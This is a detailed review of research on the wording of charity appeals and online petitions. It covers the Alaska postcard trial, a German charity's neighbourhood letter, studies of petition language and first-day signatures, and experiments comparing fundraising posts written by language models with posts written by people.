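In the last week of December 2013, every household in about two-thirds of Alaska's ZIP codes got a postcard. In some ZIP codes, the postcard showed a heart and the words "Warm your heart", an appeal to what economists call warm glow, the good feeling people get from giving. In others, it showed an outline of the state and the words "Make Alaska better for everyone". The researchers had giving records for about 540,000 people, about 169,000 of them in ZIP codes that got no postcards.

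In areas that received the heart postcard, 5.7% of people gave, compared with 4.4% in areas without a postcard. The average gift, counting people who gave nothing as zero, was $7.35 against $4.76. Privacy law kept the researchers from randomising by address, so they randomised 268 ZIP codes, few enough that the heart group could have included more of the consistently generous areas by chance. List and colleagues therefore compared how giving changed between 2013 and 2014 within each ZIP code, using the difference-in-differences calculation from the Northland example. This reduced the heart's advantage to 0.2 percentage points and $0.93. Giving in the heart areas had followed a somewhat different trend in earlier years, but the difference was negligible in the two years before the postcards.

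These adjusted figures mean that people in the heart areas were 4.5% more likely to give and gave 20% more on average. The 4.5% increase is relative to a base of 4.4%, so it amounts to about two extra donors for every thousand people. In the published version, *An Experimental Test of Fundraising Appeals Targeting Donor and Recipient Benefits* (2021), the estimates are 6.6% and 23%.

The "Make Alaska better" postcard raised the likelihood of giving by about as much as the heart postcard did, but it had no statistically significant effect on the average donation. There is only weak evidence for the conclusion in Scimex's press summary, *We're more generous charity donors when we think about benefitting ourselves*, that stressing selfish benefits is the best way to get people to donate. The estimated effect of the "Make Alaska better" postcard on the average donation was still positive, at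 $0.37, and the $0.56 difference between the two postcards was significant only at the 10% level. Comparing the heart postcard with no postcard doesn't isolate the effect of its wording, because the postcard also reminded people that the programme exists.

List and colleagues reply that a mere reminder should have worked equally well with either slogan. This is not convincing, because the two postcards' effects did not clearly differ. Both effects were smaller in Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau, where people had also seen television and radio advertising for the programme, as one would expect if the postcards worked partly as reminders.

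The trial also tested only one slogan of each kind. "Make Alaska better for everyone" is vague, and a $25 gift will not noticeably improve a state. The researchers acknowledge that this and the lack of an identifiable victim may have put people off. A more specific slogan, such as one about hot meals at an Anchorage shelter, might have done better than the heart slogan.

A year later, people in areas that received the heart postcard were still 0.28 points more likely to give than people in areas without postcards, while the map postcard's effect had disappeared. The heart postcard's lasting effect was strongest among people who had never used the programme before.

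### A line about the neighbours

Many fundraisers ask people to give as part of a team or a neighbourhood. Mitra and Gilbert found such phrases in successful Kickstarter campaigns and classed them under social identity and social proof. In *Giving from Cues*, Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026) tested one such appeal on 105,318 regular donors to the German branch of an international aid charity.

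In the summer of 2021 the charity wrote to these donors to ask for an additional yearly pledge to help children in emergencies around the world. The standard letter had the headline "Emergency Helpers needed." The other version's headline called for helpers from the donor's own postcode and region and said the charity was looking for generous neighbourhoods. Its last paragraph repeated this local appeal, and the rest of the letter was the same.

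The charity hoped the neighbourhood letter would bring in more pledges, but 0.19% of the donors who got it signed the pledge, compared with 0.28% of those who got the standard letter, a fall of 33%. Henkel and colleagues estimate that sending the neighbourhood letter to everyone would have cost the charity about €30,000 a year in pledges.

The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but its size is uncertain because only about 234 of the 105,000 recipients pledged. The percentages imply roughly 108 pledges from 38,414 standard letters and 126 from 66,904 neighbourhood letters. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the pledge rate runs from about 11% to about 55%.

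Why would a friendly line about the neighbours put people off? The authors' answer is attention. Donors want to do good, but they can't consider everyone who needs help, so they go by whoever comes to mind. A mention of the neighbourhood brings local problems to mind, and the charity works abroad. In the authors' model, a donor weighs each possible state of the world ω like this:

$$\pi_s(\omega \mid C) \propto \pi(\omega)\, S(\omega, C)$$

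Here π(ω) is how likely the donor would think state ω is on calm reflection, C is the cue, and S is how strongly the cue resembles the state, from 0 to 1. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 60% chance that money does more good abroad and a 40% chance that it does more good at home. The letter mentions her town, which resembles "at home" fully (1) and "abroad" half as much (0.5). Multiplying each chance by its resemblance gives weights of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for abroad and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for home. The chance she gives to abroad falls to 0.3 out of 0.7, or 43%, so she leans towards home without having learned anything new.

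Nobody can see what donors think about when they open a letter, so Henkel and colleagues tested the idea online. British participants divided £10 between the British Red Cross and the International Red Cross. Before donating, they read that they would later fill in a survey, unrelated to the donation, about either homelessness or victims of war. Those expecting the war survey gave the international charity £4.52 on average, compared with £4.03 from those expecting the homelessness survey.

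In another test, the researchers told some participants that they formed a group with other people from their postcode area. When asked whom they would most like to help, 90% of these participants named someone local and 6% someone abroad, compared with 67% and 24% of those who were not told about a group. They also gave less to the international charity, £4.30 compared with £4.82.

The online results are decent evidence that a passing mention can change whom people think of and where their money goes. They explain the German letters less well, because online participants had to divide a fixed sum between home and abroad, so giving more at home left less for abroad. The German donors were asked to give to a single charity and were free to give nothing.

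One of the online results also fits the theory poorly. When the researchers combined the postcode group with the survey about war victims, the theory predicts that thoughts of the neighbourhood would shift some donations back to causes at home. But in the larger of their online samples, international giving was slightly higher with the group (£4.71) than without it (£4.52), a difference that could be chance. The researchers use this result to argue against a different explanation, that the group appeal works through loyalty to the local community.

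There is reasonable evidence against some rival explanations. If donors had left the pledge to their neighbours, news that other people were giving should also have reduced donations, but in a separate experiment with the same pool of donors it increased them. If local loyalty were the cause, adding a competition between neighbourhoods should have reduced donations further, but it made no significant difference. The letter also had no detectable effect on the charity's next six fundraising rounds, which fits a brief shift of attention. That result would fit equally well if the postcode in the headline had made the letter look like junk mail.

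However, Henkel and colleagues cite earlier research by Kessler and Milkman in which group appeals increased giving to a charity that works locally. Mentioning neighbours may therefore help a petition about a local library but harm an appeal for earthquake victims abroad.

### How much a better appeal could add

Most people who start a petition or fundraiser already have some text, so the relevant comparison is between one wording and another. In the Alaskan test, the difference between the two postcards was $0.56, about 11% of the average gift that the map postcard would have produced. If that difference is real and carries over to GoFundMe, which is a lot to assume, the median medical campaign would raise about $240 more and still be thousands of dollars short of a $10,000 goal.

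Organisers would also be unable to detect an improvement of this size in their own campaigns. Suppose 1,000 people see an appeal and 4.4% of them give, as people in Alaska did without a postcard. That appeal would bring in 44 donors, and one that worked as well as the heart postcard would bring in 46. Chance alone can easily move the total by a dozen in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an organiser would need to show each version to about 170,000 people. Very few campaigns reach that many, so organisers usually cannot tell whether a rewrite helped.

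Judgement cannot reliably replace testing. The German charity has long written to donors, and its neighbourhood line followed common fundraising practice, yet the line reduced pledges by about a third. A language model trained on many fundraising letters could easily suggest the same line, even where it doesn't suit the cause, because those letters so often mention teams and neighbourhoods.

Who receives an appeal seems to matter more than which slogan it uses. In Alaska, two-thirds of the people who had given through the programme in 2013 gave again in 2014, compared with fewer than 2% of everyone else. The same heart postcard added about $7.93 per person in donations among previous donors, roughly twelve times the $0.65 it added among the rest.

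## Petitions written by people: the wording that goes with signatures

Most research on petition wording is observational, unlike the randomised experiments charities have run on their letters, and it mostly covers petitions from before language models could write them. The findings partly conflict, and wording is associated with much smaller differences in signatures than how well a petition does on its first day.

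### Reasons, feelings and morals on Change.org

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Appeal Model of Persuasion for Online Petition Success*, divided persuasive wording into three kinds. A cognitive appeal offers reasons and information, an emotional appeal stirs feelings, and a moral appeal says what is right or ought to be done. The researchers collected 45,377 finished petitions by Change.org users in the United States and scored them with General Inquirer, a decades-old set of word lists similar to LIWC.

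Each petition was scored on eight word lists, and each score was the share of the petition's words that appeared on that list. The enlightenment list covers facts and discoveries. The positive emotion list includes "great", so the word counts as positive even in "great danger".

Chen and colleagues then ran one regression on the number of signatures and another on whether the petition was marked as a victory. They controlled for the petition's length, signature goal, category and targets. The table converts their estimates into the change that goes with one extra percentage point of each kind of word.

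| Kind of word | Examples | Signatures | Odds of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: reasoning | "reason", "percent" | −1.0% | −2.0% |
| Cognitive: enlightenment | "fact", "research" | +1.1% | +2.6% |
| Cognitive: overstatement | "always", "enormous" | −1.0% | no clear link |
| Cognitive: understatement | "seem", "appear" | −1.8% | −4.5% |
| Emotional: positive | "great", "improve" | +0.9% | no clear link |
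| Emotional: negative | "shame", "hassle" | no clear link | −4.0% |
| Moral: rectitude | "right", "God" | −1.3% | no clear link |
| Moral: strong modals | "must", "should" | −5.8% | −7.6% |

These effects are small. A typical petition had about 200 words, so one percentage point is about two words. Two more positive words went with about 0.9% more signatures. Strong modals have the largest figures, but they are rare, and one extra "must" in 200 words went with about 3% fewer signatures. Length mattered more than tone, since a petition twice as long had about 19% more signatures.

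The researchers had expected reasoning words to help. They suggest that heavy reasoning tires readers, and that moral language annoys those with different values. The second idea is plausible, but counting words is a poor way to test it, because the count also includes non-moral uses, such as "right" in "right now".

They also suggest that negative wording puts off decision-makers more than it does signers. However, a petition full of words like "shame" may ask for something harder to get, such as a prosecution instead of a new crossing. The study can do little to rule this out because about three-quarters of the petitions had no category. The sample is also unusual in that it left out petitions that were still open, and 7.7% of the rest were victories, compared with less than 1% across the site in 2015.

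### Extreme words and names on government sites

In *E-Petition Popularity*, Hagen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) studied We the People, the White House's petition site. They found that petitions with extreme wording had fewer signatures, those that mentioned many names tended not to become popular, and popular ones were often about familiar topics or major events.

Clark and Lomax (2020), in *Linguistic and semantic factors in government e-petitions*, counted a petition as extreme if it contained any of a few expressions such as "very", "extremely", "wonderful" or "much more". In their full model of 1,671 petitions, these petitions had about 16% fewer signatures. Urgency, repetition and direct requests to sign or share made no clear difference.

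This agrees with the result for overstatement on Change.org. But when Clark and Lomax repeated the analysis on 3,591 British petitions from 2015 and 2016, using the same word lists and software, extreme wording made no clear difference. Mentioning one person rather than none was associated with about 7% fewer signatures in the United States but about 9% more in Britain.

Clark and Lomax suggest that a name makes an American petition seem too specific and a British one more human. Both explanations are possible, but Clark and Lomax offered them after seeing the results and could as easily have argued the reverse. The sites also had different listing rules, with We the People requiring 150 signatures and the British site five supporters. The American study therefore compared only petitions that had reached 150 signatures, which most British petitions would not have done.

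Signature counts varied more with topic than with style, which is of little use to petitioners whose topic is already set. In Britain, petitions with an extra tenth of their text about animal welfare had about 50% more signatures, while those with an extra tenth about homeless and other vulnerable people had about 22% fewer. In the American data, the topics with a clear link to signatures included guns, children and secession.

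### Rare words and difficult sentences

Markowitz (2023), in *Instrumental goal activation increases online petition support across languages*, analysed 1,047,655 petitions from five sources in eight languages. Petitions with fewer common words had more signatures and were more likely to bring about concrete change, although most writing guides recommend short, common words. Less readable petitions and those in a more formal, analytical style also had more signatures. According to Young (2023), in *Complexly worded petitions gather more signatures*, Markowitz measured readability and style only in the English petitions, and only two of the five sources recorded whether a petition had succeeded.

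Chen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that petitions should be easy to read, but they inferred this from the poor results of reasoning words. They also tested average sentence and word length, found neither significant, and dropped both from the final analysis. Markowitz's result has better support from Corpus and colleagues, who found that longer texts, higher reading grades and more varied vocabulary predicted better outcomes on Change.org before the site added its AI tool.

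Markowitz thinks difficult writing goes with more signatures because readers take it as a sign of effort. He builds on research such as Labroo and Kim's *The "Instrumentality" Heuristic*, which reports three experiments on people pursuing a goal, such as becoming kinder. People usually put effort into whatever seems most likely to achieve their goal, so they come to associate effort with usefulness. A charity that takes some effort to think about can then seem a better way of being kind. Similarly, a petition that is hard to read might seem more likely to achieve something.

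Another possibility is that experienced campaigners write like this. A policy officer at an environmental charity might write "introduce statutory limits on agricultural runoff" where a teenager would write "stop killing our river". The policy officer may also have a mailing list of 50,000 people, which would bring her petition more signatures even if nobody read past the headline.

Topics could also explain the pattern. A petition about a particular pesticide or a rare disease has to use uncommon words, and it may reach an organised group that cares a great deal. Young points out that petitions in complex language may have had more important goals. Names such as "Camden" are presumably not on a list of common words, so some of the apparent difficulty may just be detail about who did what and where.

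Markowitz's result for common words held in all eight languages, so it isn't specific to English. It also held after he controlled for the writer's political leaning, which he estimated from their wording. But neither check separates effort from experience or topic, since petitions in German, for example, may also be written by charity policy officers. One useful test would compare petitions by the same person on similar subjects. A better one would randomly show readers an easy or a difficult version of the same petition.

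Until someone runs such a test, experience seems at least as likely an explanation as effort. It requires only that organisations have more supporters than individuals do, not that readers infer anything from long words. It also fits what happened after Change.org introduced its AI tool, when ratings of a petition's quality and persuasiveness became weaker or negative predictors of success. The effort explanation might fit this too, if readers stopped believing that polished writing took effort.

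### How much is decided on the first day

Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, tracked 8,326 petitions daily on an earlier British government site. The government promised a response to any petition with 500 signatures, but 94% fell short. Of the 534 that reached 500, 230 did so on their first day, and only 31 took more than 30 days. The day of the week made no difference. Petitions about health and the environment did better than those about business, and petitions about government and politics did worse.

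The pattern was similar but slower in the United States. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2017), in *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing*, estimate that reach on the White House site took about 30 hours to fall to 0.1%, compared with ten hours in Britain. They conclude that a petition's fate is virtually set after a day or two.

Clark and Lomax's figures for 7,181 later British petitions show how far this is true:

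| Signatures in the first 24 hours | Petitions | Eventually passed 10,000 | Eventually passed 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 3,687 | 49 (1.3%) | 9 |
| 16 to 40 | 1,788 | 39 (2.2%) | 5 |
| More than 40 | 1,706 | 245 (14.4%) | 30 |

Petitions with a good first day were about ten times as likely to pass 10,000 signatures. But nine of the 44 petitions that passed 100,000 had 15 signatures or fewer after a day, so "virtually set" is too strong for the largest petitions, some of which presumably took off when a newspaper or a celebrity noticed them.

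Wording added very little to the predictions in Clark and Lomax's model. The number of first-day signatures and the number of petitions launched on the same day explained 54% of the variation in total signatures. Adding all the measures of wording, names and topics raised that to 55%.

Wording may matter more than this result suggests. If a better headline doubles a petition's first-day signatures from 20 to 40, and the petition then grows at the same rate as it would have anyway, the headline has doubled the total. But a regression that holds first-day signatures fixed compares this petition only with others that also started with 40, so it attributes none of the increase to the headline. Hagen and colleagues also controlled for first-day signatures, so both studies measure only what wording adds after the first day, when most of the growth is over.

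Leaving out first-day signatures, as Chen and colleagues did, creates the opposite problem, because signatures that came from a mailing list may then be attributed to the wording. None of these studies recorded how many people saw each petition, a figure needed to work out how persuasive it was.

Early signatures can also attract later ones. Hale and colleagues suggest that the first signers, often people close to the starter, encourage more distant acquaintances and strangers to follow. Clark and Lomax describe a natural experiment in which the British site began listing trending petitions on its home page. The listed petitions then received more signatures and the others received fewer, while the daily total barely changed. If wording brings a petition a few extra signatures early enough to get it listed, the final gain could be much larger than the table of word counts implies.

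Promotion also matters later on. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) reports that signing slowed once a petition passed an official threshold, such as 10,000 signatures, even though its text hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that petition creators campaign less after reaching a threshold, or that readers think the petition has already succeeded.

### Whether emotion helps

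There is no good evidence that emotional wording in general brings in signatures. If positive wording helps on Change.org, it helps only a little. In Chen and colleagues' sample, a petition with 2.8 percentage points more positive words, a fairly large difference for that sample, had about 2.6% more signatures. Negative wording had no clear link with signatures.

Sentiment made no clear difference on the two government sites either, but this is weak evidence that emotion doesn't matter. The researchers grouped strongly positive petitions with strongly negative ones, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Most British petitions also scored as neutral, partly because many attack a decision and then propose something better. The program averaged the two, so a petition that makes readers angry and then hopeful would look the same as one that makes them feel nothing.

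In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 1.3 million X posts that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. Petitions whose posts expressed more outrage got more likes and reposts, but no more signatures. Among petitions whose posts spread equally widely, those shared with more outrage had fewer signatures. Petitions had more signatures when their posts used words of kindness and generosity, words about taking action, or "we" and "us", although such posts spread little or no further than others.

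The researchers analysed the wording of the posts, which may differ from that of the petition itself. Still, the result is a reason for caution about judging an appeal by how often people share it. It also resembles findings from GoFundMe, where caring words were correlated with more money. In *How Do Moral Emotions Shape Political Participation?*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that emotions about other people's suffering were correlated with both more signatures and more sharing in Korean and English petitions. Concern for others therefore looks more promising than anger, though the evidence is only correlational. Even that may depend on the country, since *Understanding Supporters Response to Online Petitions* reports that the links between persuasive appeals and success on Change.org vary with cultural values.

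Porten-Cheé, Kunst and colleagues (2023) ran an online survey experiment in Australia and Germany. They varied whether petitions about climate change and welfare policy told a personal, emotional story and whether they showed a high number of signatures. The stories drew readers in, but people taking a survey have already agreed to read what they are shown, whereas someone who sees a petition on their phone can scroll past.

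## Fundraising appeals written by language models and by people

People raising money can now ask ChatGPT to improve a draft of their appeal. Researchers have evaluated these rewrites by counting the words in them, predicting how much they would help, and giving readers small sums to donate after reading them. Language models look much better on the word counts and predictions than on the donations.

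### What ChatGPT does to a medical appeal

*To believe or not to believe?* compares more than 900 medical appeals from GoFundMe with ChatGPT rewrites meant to be more effective. Larry Zhiming Xu, a communication researcher at Marquette University who worked on the study, points out that people raising money for a sick relative often have no time or energy left to write well. He and his colleagues scored both versions with LIWC, a program that counts words by category, and with a list that links words to emotions.

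According to Marquette Today's *How AI can help — and hurt — when people fundraise*, the rewrites were 37% shorter, 10.5% more emotional and 8% more analytical, and had 16% more goal-directed language about money. They scored 15.4% lower for authenticity, a measure of how spontaneous and unpolished a text sounds.

"More emotional" probably means that emotion words made up a larger share of the text. Suppose 15 of an appeal's 300 words, or 5%, are emotional. A rewrite that is 37% shorter has 189 words, and if the share of emotional words is 10.5% higher, it is about 5.5%, or roughly 10 words. The reader would see fewer emotional words, even though they make up more of the text.

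ChatGPT's shortening of the appeals may matter more than its changes to their tone. Longer texts did better among pizza requests on Reddit, petitions on Change.org and small-business campaigns on GoFundMe. If ChatGPT removed only repetition, the appeals lost nothing, but if it removed details such as the name of the hospital or the size of the bill, a stranger would have less reason to believe the story.

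Xu suspects that the rewrites score low for authenticity because they are a little too polished. It isn't clear that a low score would reduce donations. When Knight and colleagues had people rate GoFundMe appeals, authenticity ratings had no clear link with the amount raised.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 601 readers, who could not tell from the text which appeals involved AI. Telling them that an appeal involved AI lowered both cognitive trust (roughly, believing that the fundraiser is reliable) and affective trust (feeling well disposed towards the fundraiser).

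### Longer words and a brighter tone

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, made a similar comparison with much shorter texts: posts of up to 280 characters asking for donations to cancer research charities. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, wrote some of the posts, and 16 students with training in the behavioural sciences and 164 ordinary Americans wrote the rest.

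The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A difference of 1 means that the average model post scored higher than about 84% of the human posts, and a difference of 2 means that it scored higher than about 98%.

| Text feature | Model compared with trained writers | Model compared with lay writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length | +2.18 | +2.10 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.47 | +0.86 |
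| Positive tone | +1.22 | +1.03 |
| Reading grade | +1.21 | +1.07 |
| Moral words | +0.86 | +1.09 |
| Analytic style | +0.48 | +0.35 |
| Authenticity | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Negative tone | no clear difference | no clear difference |

These differences are large, especially in word length. The model's posts also expressed more emotion than people's, but all of the extra emotion was positive. To give an invented example, a model might write "Your generosity transforms groundbreaking research into lifesaving hope", while a person might write "My mom had cancer and research saved her. Please give what you can."

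Length doesn't explain why the model's vocabulary was more varied than the lay writers'. Shorter texts usually score higher on this measure, but the lay writers' posts scored lower even though they were shorter, averaging 30 words to the model's 36. The instructions don't explain the difference in emotion either, because Caffier and colleagues gave the people and the model almost the same task and allowed both to use emotionally engaging language.

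The results agree well with those from the GoFundMe rewrites. In both cases the model's text was more emotional, more analytical and less authentic than the human text, although one set of appeals told long medical stories and the other set was very short.

Earlier research is little help in predicting whether AI-written appeals should raise more money. Petitions with harder words tended to get more signatures, but Ye and colleagues found that small businesses on GoFundMe were slightly less likely to raise anything if their pages used words with more syllables. GPT-4.5 tends to use both positive and moral words, which had opposite associations with success on Change.org.

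### A predicted gain of 12 points

Ye and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a small business on GoFundMe will raise any money. The program combines many small decision trees, each of which sorts campaigns by a series of questions, such as whether the page thanks donors. They trained it on campaigns that started before April 2020, adjusted it on campaigns from April, and tested it on 1,690 that started later that year.

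Guessing "funded" for every later campaign would have been right 59.3% of the time, and a prediction model that used only the funding goal, the local population and the state of the pandemic did no better. Adding word-list features of the text raised its accuracy to 74.1%, and adding 11 text features judged by a language model raised it to 81.0%.

The researchers then chose three things that went with success and that almost any business could add to its page:

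- thanks to donors, which 62.9% of pages already included
- an explanation of why the need was urgent, which 79.6% included
- a mention of GoFundMe's matching grant, which gave $500 to small businesses that raised at least $500, and which only 9.3% included

They took 500 campaigns whose pages lacked these elements and had GPT-4 add a few sentences on each without changing the original text. They then ran both versions through the prediction program. The average predicted chance of raising money rose from 33.2% to 45.1%. That is a rise of 11.9 percentage points, or about 36% in relative terms, though the paper calls it an 11.9% increase. The prediction improved for 92% of the campaigns. Those that had failed in reality gained 16 points, compared with only 3 for those that had raised something.

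The researchers also showed pairs of versions of the same campaign to 263 Americans with household incomes above $80,000, whom they chose to resemble GoFundMe donors. Participants said which version in each pair they would rather support. Of those who compared the original with the version that had all three additions, 83% preferred the version with the additions.

A longer text might look more serious, so Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT pad the originals to the length of the version with the three additions, without adding any information. Participants preferred the padded version to the original 61% of the time. But 82% preferred the version with the three additions to the padded one, so the added information helped.

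This is good evidence that people prefer the revised version, but only weak evidence that it would bring in more donations. Participants had to choose one version and didn't have to pay anything, so 83 out of 100 could prefer the revised one even if none of them would have donated to either.

Their reasons also raise doubts about how much of this is persuasive writing. In answer to a follow-up question, 33.9% mentioned the thanks, 30.5% the matching grant, and only 5.5% urgency. The matching grant means that a donation can bring in extra money from GoFundMe, and a business owner could tell donors so in one sentence without AI.

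### Why a predicted gain is not a measured gain

The 11.9 points are a prediction based on correlations, so they have the same problem as the comparison of Maria's and Tom's petitions. A program that learns from such correlations can predict a large gain from a change that has no effect.

In a hypothetical group of 200 shop owners who each start a campaign, half are well organised. They reply to messages, know many people and share the link widely, so 70% of them raise money. The other half are disorganised, and 30% of them raise money. Thanking donors on the page has no effect in this example, but organised owners are more likely to do it.

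| | Pages with thanks | Of these, funded | Pages without thanks | Of these, funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised owners | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Disorganised owners | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 100 | 38 |

A program given only the text will find that 62% of pages with thanks raise money, compared with 38% of pages without. This pattern describes the data correctly and is useful for forecasting. If ChatGPT then adds thanks to the 100 pages that lack them, the program's prediction for those pages will rise from 38% to 62%. But the number that raise money will stay at 38, because the pages still have the same owners, with the same friends and habits.

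In symbols, the program estimates

$$P(F \mid T=1) - P(F \mid T=0)$$

while the owner wants to know

$$P(F \mid \text{do}(T=1)) - P(F \mid \text{do}(T=0))$$

F is the event that the campaign raises money, and T is 1 if the page thanks donors. The "do" means that somebody adds or removes the thank-you and changes nothing else. The two quantities are equal if the owners who thank donors are otherwise like the owners who don't. Making a program's forecasts more accurate doesn't bring the quantities closer, because a program can forecast very well from signs that have no effect on the result.

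Ye and colleagues included local income, education and the funding goal in their model, but not how well connected or hard-working each owner was.

The most important feature in their model suggests that this is a real problem. It accounts for 36% of the model's improvement in prediction, and other things being equal, campaigns that had it were 37 points more likely to raise money. The paper describes it as a statement that the campaign is for a small business, but GPT-4 was told to look for a hashtag that indicates one. Donors are unlikely to care much about a hashtag. An owner who knows which tag to use has probably read GoFundMe's advice for small businesses, and may have followed the rest of it too. Something similar could be true of owners who mention the matching grant, since they must have found out about it.

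The test is also somewhat circular. The researchers picked features that their analysis had linked with success, added them to the text, and scored the result with a model trained on the same campaigns, so the rise in scores is unsurprising.

The new sentences also differ from anything in the training data, which people wrote in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In one example, the title of a waxing studio's page mentions COVID-19 relief, but the text describes the treatments and the owner's qualifications and never says why the studio needs money. ChatGPT added that the need was pressing and that the studio was at "a critical juncture". The program is built to detect urgency, so it rates a sentence like this highly, but a donor who has read the same sentence on ten other pages may not be persuaded. The claim may also be untrue, since nothing in the owner's description supports it.

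Ye and colleagues argue that AI could make crowdfunding fairer, because the predicted gains were largest for campaigns that had failed, and because adding thanks helped women's campaigns and those from less educated cities more. This conclusion depends more than any other in the paper on the assumption that the wording itself causes campaigns to succeed. If those campaigns failed because their owners had few well-off friends, adding thanks would not change that. A trial could test the assumption by adding the sentences to a random half of several hundred live campaigns and comparing their donations with those of the other half.

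### Ten cents and six charities

Caffier and colleagues counted real donations, although very small ones, in two online experiments with 658 and 642 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Participants received $1 for taking part and a 10-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among six real cancer charities. The researchers passed the donations on.

Every participant saw six posts on one page, one for each charity, in a layout that imitated X. GPT-4.5 had written three and people had written the other three, but participants didn't know that. The researchers rotated the charities so that one participant might see a model-written post for a charity and another a human-written post for the same charity. Otherwise, participants' preferences for certain charities' names might have skewed the comparison.

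Both experiments used the same posts from the model and differed mainly in their human writers. One compared the model's posts with those of the 16 students with behavioural science training. The other compared them with posts by the 164 ordinary Americans, who got $1 each and could win another $10 if their post was among the ten that raised the most. Neither group was allowed to use AI.

| | Against trained writers | Against paid lay writers |
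|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each model post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of the bonus given to each human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Model posts' share of what donors gave | 52.7% | 55.3% |
| Rated persuasiveness of model posts (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.81 |
| Rated persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.46 |

The average model post received 12% (0.15 cents) more in donations than the average post by a trained writer and 27% (0.28 cents) more than the average post by a lay writer. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014 and p = 0.004), but who wrote a post explained only about 0.2% of the variation in donations.

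The gap was wider against the lay writers, which is a little surprising because they could win a prize and wrote some of their posts for readers like themselves. The paper suggests that the students were better writers. That may be right, but the two experiments also had different readers, and those in the lay-writer experiment gave less overall.

The researchers offer several explanations for the model's success. Its text may be more fluent and so seem more trustworthy, the model may have learned effective patterns from the many appeals in its training data, or its moral and emotional words may persuade readers. The experiments didn't test any of these explanations. To test whether moral words helped, for example, researchers would have to vary only those words in the same post.

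Readers tended to give more money to posts they rated as more persuasive. The correlations were moderate, at 0.34 and 0.38, and many posts that readers found convincing received no money.

### What a shared budget can and cannot show

The six posts competed for the same 10 cents, so the experiments measured which appeals people preferred to fund but not whether AI-written appeals make people give more in total.

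A hypothetical reader, Anna, always gives away 8 cents and keeps 2. If the model writes three of the six posts, she gives perhaps 4.2 cents to those and 3.8 cents to the others, so the model's posts shift money from one charity to another without changing her total. Another reader, Ben, would have kept everything if he had not read one particularly good post by the model, so he gives money that no charity would otherwise have received.

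It is unclear from the results whether the model-written posts changed how much people gave in total or only how they divided their donations, because every page had three human posts and three model posts. To find out, the researchers would have had to show some people only human posts and others only model posts, then compare how much money each group kept.

Caffier and colleagues checked whether the shared budget had distorted their comparison. A donor reading down the page might spend the money before reaching the last post, and in the experiment with trained writers, posts near the top did receive slightly more. But the order was random, and adjusting for it barely changed the results. A separate analysis of how each donor divided the money also favoured the model. These checks make it safer to say that readers preferred the model's posts, but they don't change anything about the case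 of Anna and Ben.

Other features of the design make it hard to know how much a real charity would gain. People may give away a 10-cent bonus from a researcher more readily than their own money, and 90% of participants in one experiment and 77% in the other gave away at least some of it. Someone scrolling through X rarely sees six requests from cancer charities side by side. None of the writers was a professional fundraiser. The posts were also fixed texts, which cannot answer a reader's doubts as a chatbot can.

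### Posts written for the wrong person

A language model can write a separate version of an appeal for every kind of reader at almost no cost, which no human writer could do. Caffier and colleagues therefore also tested personalisation. They asked participants about their age, gender, politics and religion, which gave 24 possible profiles. Both the model and the human writers wrote posts aimed at each profile.

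Each participant saw three posts from each source: one generic, one that fitted the participant's profile, and one meant for someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. The researchers call this mismatch false personalisation, and use it to simulate what happens when a charity has incorrect data about its donors.

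Against the lay writers, posts matched to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Against the trained writers, matched posts did no better than generic ones, but they received a larger share of the donated money than mismatched posts, by 3.8 percentage points.

The authors think personalisation worked better in the lay-writer experiment because those writers were writing for people like themselves and so knew their audience. That can't fully explain the difference, because the model's posts were the same in both experiments, and in the lay-writer experiment the evidence of a gain from personalisation was, if anything, stronger among the model's posts (p = 0.059) than among the human ones (p = 0.151). Neither result is significant on its own, so the difference between the experiments may be partly due to chance.

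The paper also warns that false personalisation can do worse than no personalisation. Readers in the lay-writer experiment did rate the model's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones (4.55 compared with 4.94 out of 7), and they liked them less. But neither experiment found a significant difference in donations between mismatched and generic posts, whether written by the model or by people. A charity with bad data would apparently waste its effort on personalisation, but there is little evidence that it would lose donations.

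People's mismatched posts also didn't get the low ratings that the model's mismatched posts got. Perhaps people tailored their posts less heavily, so readers were less likely to notice that a post was meant for someone else.

Judging by the donations, the model was also no better than people at personalising appeals. It had a similar advantage with all three kinds of post, which suggests that it succeeded more because of how it writes in general than because it adapted to the reader. That advantage could therefore carry over to a GoFundMe page, where every visitor reads the same text.

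### One advertisement per reader

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, avoided the shared budget by having each of their 720 readers see a single text about the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) and divide £1.50 between themselves and the charity. If one kind of text persuades people to give more, the total donated should reflect it.

People in writing-related jobs, such as journalists, translators and teachers, wrote advertisements in English or Spanish, some alone and some with an AI writing assistant. The assistant could draft text on request or rework a passage in a chosen style, for example by turning it into a personal story about what happens when nobody donates. It ran on a version of Llama 3.1 small enough for a single graphics card. Writers could earn up to £10 extra if their advertisement was among the most persuasive. The same model wrote other advertisements on its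 own, and one group of readers got the WWF's ordinary mission statement.

Readers gave £0.72 on average, and Biswas and colleagues found no difference in average donations between texts written by people, by people with AI, and by AI alone. None of the three raised more than the mission statement, which had not been written for a persuasion contest.

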